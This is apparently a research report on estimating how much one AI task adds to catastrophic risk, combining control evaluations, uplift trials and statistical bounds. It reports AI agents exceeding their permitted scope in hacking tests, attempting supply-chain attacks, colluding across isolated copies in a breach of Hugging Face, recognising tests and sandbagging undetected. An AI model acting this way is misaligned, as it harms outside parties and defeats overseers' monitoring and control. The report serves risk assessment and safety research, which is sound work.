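# Estimating how much a single AI task adds to catastrophic risk: combining control evaluations with uplift studies

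## The risk one task adds, and the two kinds of evidence about it

Developers of advanced AI systems increasingly give them work that people used to do, such as writing software, running experiments and analysing biological data. Researchers who study catastrophic risk worry that this could go badly wrong in two ways. First, a system may do damage that nobody asked for because it is misaligned, which *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) defines as having a propensity to behave in ways that conflict with the intentions of its developers, its users or society. Second, the system may do what its users ask, and people may use the result to cause harm. Most published assessments rate these dangers for a whole model or a whole company. But each time someone assigns a system a task, there is a narrower question of how much that task adds to the chance of catastrophe.

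A developer has a capable model that it does not fully trust and enough computing power for one large project, and it wants to know which of three projects would add the least risk. The model could automate safety experiments by designing and running tests of how other AI systems behave. It could find and patch flaws in software that banks, hospitals and power companies run. Or it could help a laboratory design vaccines. Each project is worth doing, but each could go wrong in a different way. A misaligned model could distort the results of the safety experiments, leading the developer to trust a system it should not. In the software project, the model could add a new flaw while patching others, or it could report the existing flaws honestly and a criminal could obtain the list. Vaccine work produces knowledge about pathogens, some of which might help someone spread disease deliberately.

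Published advice on this choice is mostly qualitative. The online essay *Desiderata of good problems to hand off to AIs* lists properties that make a research problem more or less suitable for AI labour, but attaches no probabilities to them. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (2025) is more formal and treats delegation as an expected value calculation, under which a misaligned but capable agent can be a better choice than a perfectly aligned agent with little reach. To calculate expected value for the three projects, the developer needs a numerical estimate of how much each one puts at risk.

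### A difference of two probabilities

That figure is the catastrophe increment: the probability of catastrophe if the model does the task, minus the probability if it does not.

Δ = P(catastrophe if the model does the task) − P(catastrophe if it does not)

Both probabilities need a stated event and a stated period. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024), a framework for arguing that an AI system is safe to deploy, uses "catastrophe" for devastation above a chosen severity and gives billions of dollars in damage or thousands of deaths as examples. California's law on advanced AI, SB-53, sets a far lower threshold. According to *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026), the law counts a risk as catastrophic if it contributes materially to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or to more than one billion dollars in damage. More events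 meet the lower threshold, so the risk a task adds under one definition is a poor guide to the risk it adds under the other.

The second probability in the formula is the baseline, the level of risk without the task. It depends on what we assume would happen if the model did not do the work. Nobody might do it, people might do it more slowly, or another company's model might do it next month. If human scientists would have published the same vaccine research a year later, the AI's version gives a would-be attacker a one-year head start. If nobody would ever have done the research, the task adds all of the risk from it.

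Clymer and colleagues use a similar comparison to define cause. In their definition, an AI system causes a catastrophe if the catastrophe occurs and would have been unlikely without the system's direct involvement. This classifies each catastrophe as either caused by the system or not. The increment in risk is a finer measure because it also counts a task that raises the chance of catastrophe from 1.0 to 1.1 percent, even though ten out of every eleven catastrophes would have happened anyway.

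The risk a task adds can be negative, so leaving the task undone can be riskier than doing it. Software patches close holes that attackers would have used, vaccines limit epidemics, and good safety experiments may keep a dangerous system out of use. Forethought's *AI Tools for Existential Security* argues for deliberately speeding up AI applications that lower existential risk, for instance by persuading those who allocate computing power to prioritize them.

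### The misalignment term and the output term

Two parts push the increment up and one pulls it down:

Δ = M + O − B

M is the misalignment term, the part that comes from the model itself acting against its developers' intentions during the task. O is the output term, the part that comes from people misusing what the model honestly produced. B is the protection that the finished work gives, less the harm from any honest mistakes in it. Such mistakes need a place somewhere, since they are neither sabotage nor misuse. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, leaves both "honest mistakes" and intentional misuse out of the misalignment threat model in its alignment risk update of April 2026. (Strictly, the sum counts twice the rare case in which sabotage and misuse would each have been enough for a catastrophe. While both terms are small this hardly matters.)

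Suppose, using invented figures, that the patching project has a 2 in 100,000 chance of causing a catastrophe through sabotage and a 1 in 100,000 chance through misuse, but lowers the existing risk by 10 in 100,000. Its net increment to risk is minus 7 in 100,000.

Keeping M and O separate is useful in practice because a single combined figure would hide any tradeoff between them. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025), in *Misalignment or misuse?*, argue that misaligned general AI and aligned general AI in the wrong hands both carry catastrophic risk. They also argue that many current alignment techniques plausibly increase the danger of misuse, though they think this tradeoff is avoidable in principle. Where it does occur, a developer who retrains a model to align it lowers M but raises O.

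The misalignment term is a product of four probabilities:

M = q × a × p × h

- q is the probability that the model is misaligned.
- a is the probability that a misaligned model attempts harm on this task.
- p is the probability that an attempt succeeds despite the safeguards.
- h is the probability that a successful attempt leads to a catastrophe that would not otherwise have happened.

Each factor is conditional on the ones before it, so the product follows from the chain rule of probability. This holds even if the factors depend on each other, as they may well do. For example, how often a model attempts harm could depend on how likely it is to succeed. If q is 10 percent, a is 5 percent, p is 2 percent and h is 1 percent, then M is one in a million.

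Other authors divide the same chain differently. Bengio and colleagues divide the risk of losing control over an AI system into its capabilities, its propensity to use them against human intentions, and the environment in which it operates. Propensity covers q and a. The environment affects p through the AI system's access and permissions, and h through the importance of the systems it touches. *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control* (2026) uses misaligned motive, harmful capability and the ability to evade monitoring as its factors, and p combines the last two.

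Separating q from a helps when comparing tasks. The model is the same whichever project the developer picks, so q is the same too, while a, p and h change with the project. Tasks can therefore be ranked by the misalignment term alone without a value for q, but adding the output term can make the ranking depend on q. Suppose that, in chances per million, one task has M = 4 and O = 1 and another has M = 1 and O = 3. The second is safer, with a total of 4 against 5. If q is halved, the totals become 3 for the first task and 3.5 for the second, so the first is safer. Weighing sabotage against misuse therefore requires some estimate of how likely misalignment is.

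The output term has two factors:

O = r × u

Here r is the probability that the task produces a hazardous output that reaches someone able and willing to use it, and u is the resulting increase in the probability of catastrophe. Security and publication policy mainly affect r, since a data set kept inside one laboratory reaches fewer people than the same data set in a public archive. Anterola and colleagues account for a related factor, how a developer releases a model, with a multiplier. The multiplier is 1 for access through a public interface, less than 1 for restricted access, and may be more than 1 for a model whose files anyone can download.

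Anterola and colleagues' model of misuse also has a structure similar to u. For each route to harm, they multiply the number of attempts per year by the chance of success and the damage per success, then subtract the same product for a world without AI. The result is the expected harm per year from a whole model, so converting it to a probability for one task requires further assumptions. They describe the parameter values in their cyber example as their own illustrative priors, and they judge the evidence on biological risk too limited to support a numerical estimate.

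### What a control evaluation measures

A control evaluation measures how often a model would succeed in causing harm despite the safeguards, assuming it is trying to. Testers, called a red team, play the part of the misaligned model. In the notation above, the evaluation sets q and a to 1 and estimates p.

Clymer and colleagues use an analogy to show where this kind of evidence fits. A diamond may be safe from a robber because he is an infant, because he is in jail, or because he does not steal. The infant corresponds to an argument from inability, under which the model could not do the harm in any realistic setting. The jail corresponds to an argument from control, under which the model might do the harm elsewhere but cannot within the developer's restrictions. Both are claims about p. The honest robber corresponds to an argument from trustworthiness, which is a claim about q and a. In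 their account, control arguments rest on the conservative assumption that some models and users pursue their best available strategy for causing a catastrophe.

Control evaluations start from this pessimistic assumption because q is very hard to measure. According to Bengio and colleagues, models now more often distinguish test settings from real use, which makes good behaviour in a test weaker evidence of good behaviour afterwards. A control evaluation avoids this problem because it doesn't try to establish whether the model is misaligned, but its result leaves much of the developer's question unanswered. If the test shows that p is at most 2 percent, and the developer knows nothing about the other three factors, each of them could be as high as 1, so the developer can conclude only that M is at most 2 percent. In the invented example above, M was one in a million, which is 20,000 times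 smaller. Lowering the estimate from 2 percent to a figure like that requires other evidence or judgement, for example through expert elicitation, a structured procedure for obtaining probabilities or quantities from experts.

The estimate of p is also only as good as the attack used to produce it. Clymer and colleagues require the red team to be "sufficiently competitive" with the AI systems and malicious users whose strategies it tries to anticipate. The estimate also depends heavily on capability elicitation, which is testers' effort to get a model to perform at its best. If the model performs worse in the test than it could in a real attack, the measured success rate will be too low, and repeating the same test will not correct it. Bengio and colleagues still call the field of AI control "nascent".

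Finally, the test measures only a stand-in for harm. It doesn't show whether a flaw that survived review in a simulated company would have led to a disaster in a real one. That depends on h, and estimating h requires knowledge of hospitals and power grids more than of AI models.

### What an uplift study measures

An uplift study compares how well people do a hazardous task, or a safe stand-in for it, with and without AI help. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) describes the usual design, in which one group has access to the model, a control group does not, and researchers take the difference in performance as evidence of what the model contributes to real-world risk. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) reports a study that compared a model that was not yet public with internet access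 alone. The researchers invited over 7,000 people without expert knowledge and ended with 527 usable teams across chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear topics.

An uplift study has a control group, unlike ordinary red-teaming for misuse, in which testers try to get dangerous content out of a model and stop once they have it. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) objects that reports of red-teaming rarely include a baseline, so they don't show what a motivated person could have done with a search engine. It recommends testing people with ordinary tools, the model by itself, and people with the model. Its main measure is a ratio, U, the performance of people with AI divided by that of people without it. When unaided people cannot do the task at all, U is infinite, which the paper treats as a warning sign of a new capability.

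A ratio transfers well between studies but gives little information about absolute risk. U is 2 whether AI help raises the success rate from 1 to 2 percent or from 40 to 80 percent, but the second increase adds forty times as many successes per attempt. The catastrophe increment is a difference, so calculating it requires both rates.

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) points out that the word "uplift" presupposes an improvement, whereas the effect of AI access in a trial can be zero or negative. It also notes that OpenAI has used the word for changes between versions of a model rather than changes in what people can do. A laboratory study, *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), calls uplift "not well defined" and recommends deriving the measure from an explicit model of the risk, including who the attacker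 is and what they want. The output term also depends on who the attacker is, because its first factor, r, refers to people able and willing to do harm. A trial with student volunteers is therefore informative about r only to the extent that the volunteers resemble those people.

An uplift study assumes that the model does its best to help participants who ask for assistance, whereas a control evaluation assumes that the model is hostile. If the model secretly held back, the measured effect would be too small, and the study can't measure the harm that such a model might do by other means. Uplift results are therefore evidence about O but not about M.

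Even for O, uplift studies are only an approximate fit. Participants in an uplift study can question the model and correct it, whereas an outsider who obtains the vaccine project's results has only a data set or a paper. A study designed to estimate the output term for that project would give one group its results and another group only what was already public. Published trials instead measure the effect of access to a model, and they use safe stand-in tasks. Vaccaro and colleagues concede that performance on such tasks does not always predict performance on the real ones.

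So neither kind of study measures the increment. A control evaluation provides one factor of M, an uplift study provides indirect evidence about one factor of O, and neither measures B.

### Confidence intervals, credible intervals and upper bounds

Results from such studies come with ranges, and similar-looking ranges can mean different things. For example, suppose a red team runs 100 independent trials and the simulated attack succeeds in 10 of them.

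A **confidence interval** is a range produced by a method that captures the true value in a stated share of repeated experiments. For 10 successes in 100 trials, a standard method gives a 95 percent confidence interval of about 5 to 18 percent. If the team repeated the experiment many times and computed an interval each time, at least 95 percent of those intervals would contain the true success rate. The 95 percent describes the method, though people often misread it as the probability that the true rate lies between 5 and 18 percent.

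A **credible interval** does give the probability that the success rate lies in a particular range, but it requires a prior, which describes what the analyst believed before seeing the data. Two analysts who see the same 100 trials can therefore reach different intervals. One who began by treating every success rate from 0 to 100 percent as equally likely would be 95 percent sure that the rate lies between about 6 and 17 percent. One with a more favourable prior, equivalent to having already seen 90 trials without a success, would put it between about 3 and 9 percent.

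An **upper bound** is a value that the true figure is claimed not to exceed, at a stated level of confidence. In the example, the upper bound is about 16 percent at 95 percent confidence and about 19 percent at 99 percent confidence. You can't compare two bounds without knowing their confidence levels. Safety arguments tend to use upper bounds because a developer seldom minds if the risk turns out lower than claimed.

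All of these ranges cover only chance variation in a limited number of trials. None allows for a red team that was weaker than the model it imitated. Some assessments give only a verbal rating, which states the risk level in words. Anthropic's April 2026 update puts the overall risk in its misalignment threat model at "very low, but higher than for previous models". This compares the model's risk with that of earlier models, but nobody can multiply it by h or add it to O.

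### Attempts to cover both terms

As of October 2026, no published study appears to combine control evaluations and uplift studies to estimate the risk a single task adds. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) notes more generally that existing analyses of catastrophic AI risk are hard to use directly for decisions such as which safeguards to prioritize or where to set a threshold.

Several works come close to estimating the risk that one task adds. Clymer and colleagues count both misuse and autonomous action by AI systems as causes of catastrophe, and they allow an assessor to attach probabilities to each step of the argument and aggregate them. They analyze subsystems, such as a model together with the software that monitors its outputs, so a developer would have to redo the analysis for each project. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and Avyay M.,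 2025) borrows methods from nuclear power and aerospace to combine all the risks an assessor has considered into one report card for a whole system. Anthropic's risk report of August 2026 also covers both misuse and autonomous action. According to *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, a blog post analyzing the report, it breaks misalignment harm into products of three factors, rates most of them in words such as "low", and handles chemical and biological weapons as a separate and less formal threat model.

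*Unaccountable Delegation, Fading Skills* (2026) assesses risk task by task. The study used descriptions of 2,078 job tasks from an occupational database and a structured prompt to generate 8,356 scenarios of what could go wrong if an AI agent did or assisted with the work, then labelled each scenario by severity. Forty-five workers and a separate language model found the scenarios highly plausible. However, the scenarios concern workplace harm, and their severity labels don't measure how often an AI would succeed against safeguards or compare people with and without AI.

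## Failure rates in test runs: the UK AI Security Institute's counts of 2026

The most direct way to measure misbehaviour is to give a model the same kind of task many times and count how often it misbehaves. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organization, published several such counts in 2026. They come from tests of hacking skill, in which an AI agent (a model that works through a task by itself over many steps) tries to break into a practice network.

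### Ten runs out of 122

According to AISI's *Incident Report* of August 2026, the institute ran one hacking challenge 122 times in July, using seven models. In ten of those runs, an agent acted on the live internet against people and organisations outside the test. The institute catalogued 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two in a single run of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into an open-source project, but a human maintainer refused it. The institute found no evidence that the actions caused real-world harm.

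The test conditions differed from ordinary use. AISI had switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, filters that normally block dangerous activity, and deliberately left internet access on so that agents could download tools. OpenAI adds that the instructions listed the networks the agents could attack and named several systems they could not, but did not explain how they could use the internet. In some runs, a faulty prompt also led the agent to conclude, wrongly, that it could not solve the challenge within the rules. AISI thinks near-impossible tasks make models more likely to break rules, though some agents broke them even when they had everything they needed.

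Ten runs in 122 is 8.2 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval of about 4 to 15 percent. The rate has to be calculated per run, because dividing the 19 actions by 122 would count a run several times if the agent acted repeatedly in it.

Even the interval for runs is hard to apply to any particular model. Both of GPT-5.6 Sol's actions came from one run, so the other nine runs must belong to Mythos 5. Nine of Mythos 5's 43 runs is a rate of 21 percent, with an interval of 10 to 36 percent. GPT-5.6 Sol's rate was 1 in 35, or about 3 percent, and the remaining five models had no such runs among their combined 44. The overall figure of 8.2 percent therefore depends on how many runs the testers chose to give each model, and it would probably have been higher with more runs of Mythos 5.

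The runs also influenced one another, because one agent left behind material that later agents found and used. AISI traces most of the 19 actions to a single line of activity. The formula for the 4 to 15 percent interval assumes that the runs are independent, so the real uncertainty is wider.

### The September test and its follow-up

AISI then built a test that recreates this kind of situation without touching the real internet. *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks* (Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2026) describes 100 invented scenarios, each run five times, in which other language models simulate everything the agent sees. The researchers again switched off the cyber classifiers and counted how often an agent reached the last stage of a supply-chain attack, an attempt to slip malicious code into software that other people rely on. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra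 did so in 29.2 percent of runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3 percent and GPT-5.5 in none, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). Souly and colleagues treat these rates as lower bounds because some runs reached their budget limit while the agent was still at an earlier stage.

Five runs of one scenario give less information than single runs of five scenarios. If all 500 runs were independent, the 95 percent interval around 29.2 percent would be about 25 to 33 percent. If the five runs of a scenario always ended the same way, there would effectively be only 100 observations, and the interval would be about 20 to 39 percent. The correct width is somewhere between these two.

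Changing the instructions affected the count much more than sampling error did. In the ten scenarios that had most often produced out-of-scope behaviour in early testing, GPT-6 Astra reached the last stage in 26 of 50 runs. Souly and colleagues then added one sentence stating that anything not listed as in scope was out of scope, and the count fell to 4 of 49. One added sentence can therefore cut the probability that a model attempts harm on a task by a factor of six. A developer who applies a figure from a hacking test to a software-patching project assumes that the two sets of instructions are equally clear.

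The choice of scenarios matters just as much. OpenAI tested whether models exceed their permitted scope when a task is difficult or impossible. Without production safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol exceeded its scope in 48 percent of cases and GPT-6 Astra in none, which reverses AISI's ranking of the two models. In an update to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI cautions that observing no failures does not establish reliability across settings. AISI also published a broader count in July, covering any out-of-scope or prohibited action that an agent took to reach its goal. Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026) reports a rate of 12.6 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol on this count. GPT-5.6 Sol therefore has four published rates from a single summer (about 3, 6, 13 and 48 percent), each for a different definition of failure and a different set of situations.

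Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues later ran the simulated test on eight models (*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, 2026). The figures below show the share of runs that reached the last stage.

| Model | Developer | Share of runs |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Anthropic | 60% |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 32% |
| Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | 8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 7% |
| Opus 5 | Anthropic | 1% |
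| Mythos 5.1 | Anthropic | 0.3% |
| Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 0% |

The two zeros at the bottom probably have different explanations. When GPT-5.5 stopped short of an attack, it mostly cited practical obstacles in its written reasoning, so a more capable model with the same inclinations might have carried on. Opus 5.5 mostly reasoned that an attack would be harmful or out of scope, as a developer would hope. But Anthropic's newer models also suspected that they were in an alignment test far more often than Mythos 5, which raised that possibility in only 2 percent of runs. Järviniemi and colleagues say they cannot tell whether the newer models are better aligned or better at recognising the test.

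Awareness can also inflate the count. GPT-6 Astra stated in 89 percent of its runs that its tool results were fabricated. If it attacked because it took the targets to be imaginary, 32 percent overestimates how often it would attack real ones. Souly and colleagues think this may have driven some of the behaviour, but they point out that the model sometimes attacked targets it had earlier described as probably real, and that the attacks broke its instructions either way.

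Asking a model what it would do cannot replace running it. Järviniemi and colleagues reconstructed the July incident and compared seven models' answers with their actions. Six of them often went ahead with the attack in circumstances where they said, when asked directly, that it would harm real people.

These counts all measure propensity, or what a model did when it had the chance. AISI describes measuring propensity as a significantly harder scientific problem than measuring what a model can do. The counts are evidence about the first two factors of the misalignment term, but they provide very little evidence about p, the chance that a determined attempt succeeds. This is because the agents were trying to solve a hacking challenge, and nobody had told them to do as much damage as they could. None of the ten July runs led to known harm, but even if we treat them as ten independent failed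 attempts at harm, that result is compatible with a success rate as high as 26 percent.

### What a clean record supports

A control evaluation does estimate p. The most reassuring result it can produce is a count of zero, and it is easy to calculate what a zero is worth. If each attempt succeeds with probability p and the attempts are independent, the chance of seeing no successes in n attempts is

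(1 − p)ⁿ

The 95 percent upper bound is the largest success rate p at which there would still be at least a 5 percent chance of seeing no successes. For 300 attempts, solving (1 − p)³⁰⁰ = 0.05 gives p = 0.99 percent. For n attempts, the bound is approximately 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. At 99 percent confidence, the bound for 300 attempts rises to about 1.5 percent. With one success in the 300 attempts, the 95 percent bound would be about 1.6 percent.

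The bound shrinks only in proportion to the number of attempts, so testing cannot practically establish that a probability is very small. To show with 95 percent confidence that p is below one in a million, a red team would need about 3 million attempts without a success. A typical run by OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra on AISI's hardest hacking test cost $168 and took 15.4 hours, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). Three million runs at that price would cost about $500 million, and the developer would have to repeat them whenever the model or the safeguards changed.

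The attempts also have to be different enough to count separately. Suppose the red team has ten plans and tries each one 30 times. If each plan either always works against the safeguards or always fails, the repeats add no information and the team has effectively made ten attempts. The bound is then 26 percent instead of 1 percent, although a report of 300 attempts without a success would still be accurate.

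### Whether the red team is as able as the model

A bound applies to a misaligned model only if the red team attacks at least as well as that model would, no matter how many attempts the bound is based on.

Such a bound can go out of date quickly, as AISI found with a practice network called Zero Energy. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that the institute spent five months building the network and predicted that no model released in 2026 would break into it. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. In December 2026, AISI announced that GPT-6.2 Astra had succeeded in all 12 of its attempts and that GPT-6 Astra had succeeded in every run it finished. Twelve successes in 12 attempts imply a success rate of at least 78 percent, at 95 percent confidence.

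Zero Energy was not a control evaluation. Help Net Security lists AISI's caveats, including that no security staff were watching the network and that a configuration error gave the models a better starting position than intended. The jump from never succeeding to always succeeding still matters for control evaluations. A red team built around GPT-5.6 Sol would have recorded a long run of failures, and the resulting bound, though sound for that model, would not have applied to its successors.

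A red team can also perform worse than a model because it had less time or computing power. AISI has found that raising the usual caps on an agent's computing power changes its measured capability. A developer who lets a model work on a project for weeks therefore learns little from red-team attempts that ended after an hour.

One remedy is to have the model itself play the attacker, since nothing matches its ability more closely. But a misaligned model that recognises the exercise has a reason to perform badly, because a low score may lead to looser safeguards, and control evaluations are supposed to avoid this problem. OpenAI reports that when its testers told GPT-6 Astra to underperform in evaluations, the model could do so without detection. OpenAI did not present this as something the model does unprompted.

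Suppose, as an idealisation, that the model recognises the test and holds back in a share w of the n trials. Only the remaining n(1 − w) trials are then informative. With 300 trials and w = 80 percent, 60 trials are informative, and the bound rises from 1 percent to about 5 percent. If the model recognises every trial, the evaluation gives no bound. The same calculation applies to the propensity counts. The measured rate of 0.3 percent for Mythos 5.1 would correspond to a true rate of 3 percent if the model had recognised the test and behaved well in nine trials out of ten.

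Nobody knows w precisely. Testers can read a model's written reasoning for signs that it suspects a test, but they miss suspicions it doesn't write down. Järviniemi and colleagues found that Mythos 5 seldom raised the possibility while working, but when they asked it afterwards, it identified the exercise as at least partly an alignment test 45 percent of the time. That figure could overestimate w, since the question itself may have prompted the thought.

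### How risk adds up over many tasks

A developer that relies on a model will give it thousands of tasks, and a small risk on each could add up to a large one. The total depends heavily on whether the tasks fail for the same reason. Suppose there is a 1 percent chance that the model is misaligned (q = 0.01), that a misaligned model attempts harm on each of 1,000 tasks, and that each attempt has a 1 percent chance of success (p = 0.01). For simplicity, this example counts every success as a catastrophe.

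If misalignment is one persistent cause, the model is either misaligned on all 1,000 tasks or on none of them. A misaligned model is then almost certain to succeed at least once, and the total is close to q itself:

q × (1 − (1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰) = 0.01 × 0.99996 ≈ 1%

If we treat the tasks as independent, each one carries its own risk of q × p = 0.0001, and the total is much larger:

1 − (1 − 0.0001)¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 9.5%

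The expected number of successful attacks is 0.1 in both calculations, but the chance of at least one success differs. With a persistent cause, there is a 99 percent chance of no attacks and a 1 percent chance of a model that succeeds about ten times. At least one success is more likely with independent tasks, because the successes are spread across more of the possible outcomes.

For misalignment, the persistent version is closer to the truth because the same model does every task, whereas independence would make sense if the developer drew a new model at random each time. Adding up separate estimates for each task therefore overstates the chance that anything goes wrong and obscures how much could go wrong at once. Persistence also makes the risk a task adds depend on what else the model is doing. In the example, the first 69 tasks account for half of the 1 percent, and the thousandth adds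 almost nothing.

The success rate can have a persistent cause too. Perhaps there is a 1 percent chance that the safeguards have a gap which a misaligned model could always exploit, and otherwise every attempt fails. The total is then q × p, or 0.01 percent, however many tasks the model does. The same q and p can therefore give a total anywhere from 0.01 to 9.5 percent. The success rate alone doesn't determine where in this range the total falls, so a control evaluation would be more useful if it also reported whether the successes came from one weakness or many.

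So far the example assumes that failed attempts have no consequences, whereas a developer that catches a model attempting sabotage would presumably stop using it. Let c be the probability that the developer catches an attempt before it succeeds. Each attempt by a misaligned model then ends in success (p), in withdrawal (c) or in neither, in which case the model goes on to the next task. The chance that it succeeds before the developer withdraws it is a geometric series:

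p + (1 − p − c)p + (1 − p − c)²p + … = p / (p + c)

As the number of tasks grows, the total risk approaches q × p/(p + c). AISI's July incident gives a crude estimate of c. The institute's security monitoring flagged one run, and the institute stopped all the related evaluations within an hour. Its review of the other runs found nine more with unsanctioned actions, so monitoring had flagged one run in ten, which suggests c = 0.1. The table below compares the total risk for different numbers of tasks.

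| Number of tasks | Independent tasks | One persistent cause | One persistent cause, withdrawn when caught (c = 0.1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01% | 0.01% | 0.01% |
| 10 | 0.10% | 0.10% | 0.06% |
| 100 | 1.0% | 0.63% | 0.09% |
| 1,000 | 9.5% | 1.0% | 0.09% |
| 10,000 | 63% | 1.0% | 0.09% |

Even a 10 percent chance of catching each attempt cuts the long-run total by a factor of eleven. Over a long series of tasks, the total depends on the ratio of p to c, so evaluators should count the attempts that the safeguards caught as carefully as the ones that got through. Suppose the safeguards caught 240 of 300 attempts and none succeeded. With c at 80 percent and p at its upper bound of 1 percent, a misaligned model would have at most about a 1.2 percent chance of ever succeeding.

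The formula makes some generous assumptions. A developer might explain away the first warning, or replace the model with a successor that has the same flaw. A misaligned model might also attempt nothing until it reached a task where its odds were unusually good, which would make the average values of p and c irrelevant. The formula also assumes that attempts come one after another. If many copies of a model act at once, catching one doesn't stop the rest.

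### Evidence that failures cluster

Many copies acted together in July 2026, when agents from one of OpenAI's internal evaluations broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, investigated the breach and reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack. If each agent had misbehaved independently at the 8.2 percent rate from AISI's July test, about 98 would have done so, and the number would almost never have exceeded 130.

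That comparison doesn't prove clustering, because OpenAI's agents had a different task and each might have had an independent 58 percent chance of attacking. But METR also found that the agents, which were supposed to be isolated, had exchanged messages and files, so their decisions were not independent. They also shared a model, a task and an environment, any of which could have led many of them to act the same way. The effect on the sum over tasks is similar. If 700 agents each make an attempt with a 1 percent chance of success before anyone can intervene, the probability that at least one succeeds is 99.9 percent.

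Failures can cluster even when agents have no contact with each other. Anthropic examined four incidents in which its Claude models reached real systems during cybersecurity evaluations. All four occurred in evaluations built by the same outside partner, and in each, a configuration error had connected the models to the internet although they had been told they had no access. Anthropic then had Claude review 9.2 million transcripts that an initial scan had flagged for signs of internet access, and it found no other case as severe. Dividing four by 9.2 million gives about one in 2.3 million, but that average would greatly understate the risk for a task with the same configuration error.

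The errors in the environment were part of the cause. This helps a developer comparing projects, because it can check whether a project gives the model access that the instructions don't mention, even though it can't easily change whether the model is misaligned. The three projects in the running example could differ considerably in this respect, since patching a hospital's software requires access to real systems and designing safety experiments may not.

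### Forecasting behaviour too rare to observe

A developer planning a million tasks also has to consider rare behaviour that a test of practical size would probably miss. If a model does something dangerous once in 10,000 tasks, a test of 500 runs has about a 5 percent chance of showing it at least once, while a million tasks would produce about 100 cases.

Jones and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, try to predict such cases from smaller tests. For each prompt in a test set, they estimate the elicitation probability, which is the chance that the model's response shows a given behaviour. Some prompts have a much higher elicitation probability than others. The estimate can be informative even when no response in the test shows the behaviour, because a language model assigns a probability to every possible output and a tester can calculate how likely a particular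 bad response was. Jones and colleagues then work out how the highest elicitation probabilities grow as the test set gets larger, and extend that trend to the number of prompts expected in real use.

Suppose the worst prompt in a typical batch of 10 has a one in 10 million chance of producing the behaviour, the worst in 100 has a one in a million chance, and the worst in 1,000 has a one in 100,000 chance. Each tenfold increase in prompts multiplies the highest probability by ten. If this continues, the worst of a million prompts will have a 1 percent chance, although the developer has tested only 1,000. The closest earlier work, by Wu and Hilton in 2024, addressed a narrower problem, the probability that a model produces one specific token (a word or part of a word) on artificially generated prompts.

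The forecast is reliable only if the trend continues. The test prompts must come from the same population as the real ones, and AISI's results show how much can depend on a single sentence. Danger must also increase smoothly from ordinary prompts to extreme ones. A model that behaved well until it met one particular condition, such as access to a power company's live systems, would show no trend in a test that lacked this condition. Long tasks add a practical difficulty, because an agent can reach the same harmful result through too many sequences of actions for a tester to add up all their probabilities.

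AISI's simulated test deals with the rarity of failures in another way, by placing models in situations like those in which earlier models misbehaved. This produces enough failures to count, but the developer must still estimate how often such situations arise. If one task in 10,000 resembled the September scenarios, GPT-6 Astra's 29 percent failure rate in those scenarios would amount to about 3 failures per 100,000 tasks overall. If one task in 100 did, it would be about 3 per 1,000.

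OpenAI instead sampled more typical work. In a simulation based on more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, GPT-6 Astra received roughly half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. That is a large sample for an AI evaluation, but if some kind of sabotage never appeared in it, the 95 percent upper bound on its frequency would still be about 1 in 18,000 tasks. This bound doesn't account for the possibility that the model recognised the simulation and behaved differently.

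## Uplift trials: what a difference between two groups of people measures

Uplift studies provide the main evidence on the output term, the risk from human misuse. Counting how often a model misbehaves provides no information about it. Two uplift studies, both in biology, seem to contradict each other. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) found that 5.2 percent of novices with AI access completed a sequence of laboratory tasks, against 6.6 percent of those with only the internet. But when Anthropic asked people to write plans for acquiring a biological weapon, those who used its Claude Opus 4 model scored 2.53 times as high as those who did not.

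### Eight weeks in a laboratory and two days at a desk

The two trials differed in almost every part of their design.

| | Hong and colleagues | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 153 people with at most two weeks of relevant laboratory experience | Groups of 8 to 10 outside contractors |
| Time allowed | 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks | Up to two days |
| Control group | Internet, with AI tools blocked | Basic internet resources |
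| AI group | The same, plus models from three leading developers | The same, plus Claude without its safeguards |
| Outcome | Completing three core laboratory tasks | Score of a written plan |
| Grading | Laboratory measurements, by staff who did not know who had used AI | Deloitte, a consultancy, using a detailed rubric |
| Result without AI | 5 of 76 people (6.6%) | 25% ± 13% |
| Result with AI | 4 of 77 people (5.2%) | 63% ± 13% |

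Hong and colleagues set five tasks that together model building a virus from its genetic sequence, using only harmless materials. Three of the five formed the core sequence. Participants received a goal for each task but no instructions, and had to pick the right materials from a long inventory. The researchers randomly assigned people to groups and registered their main outcome before the work began. They counted the 25 participants who dropped out or missed too many sessions as failures. They lowered the success threshold for one task after the study, but before learning who had been in which group.

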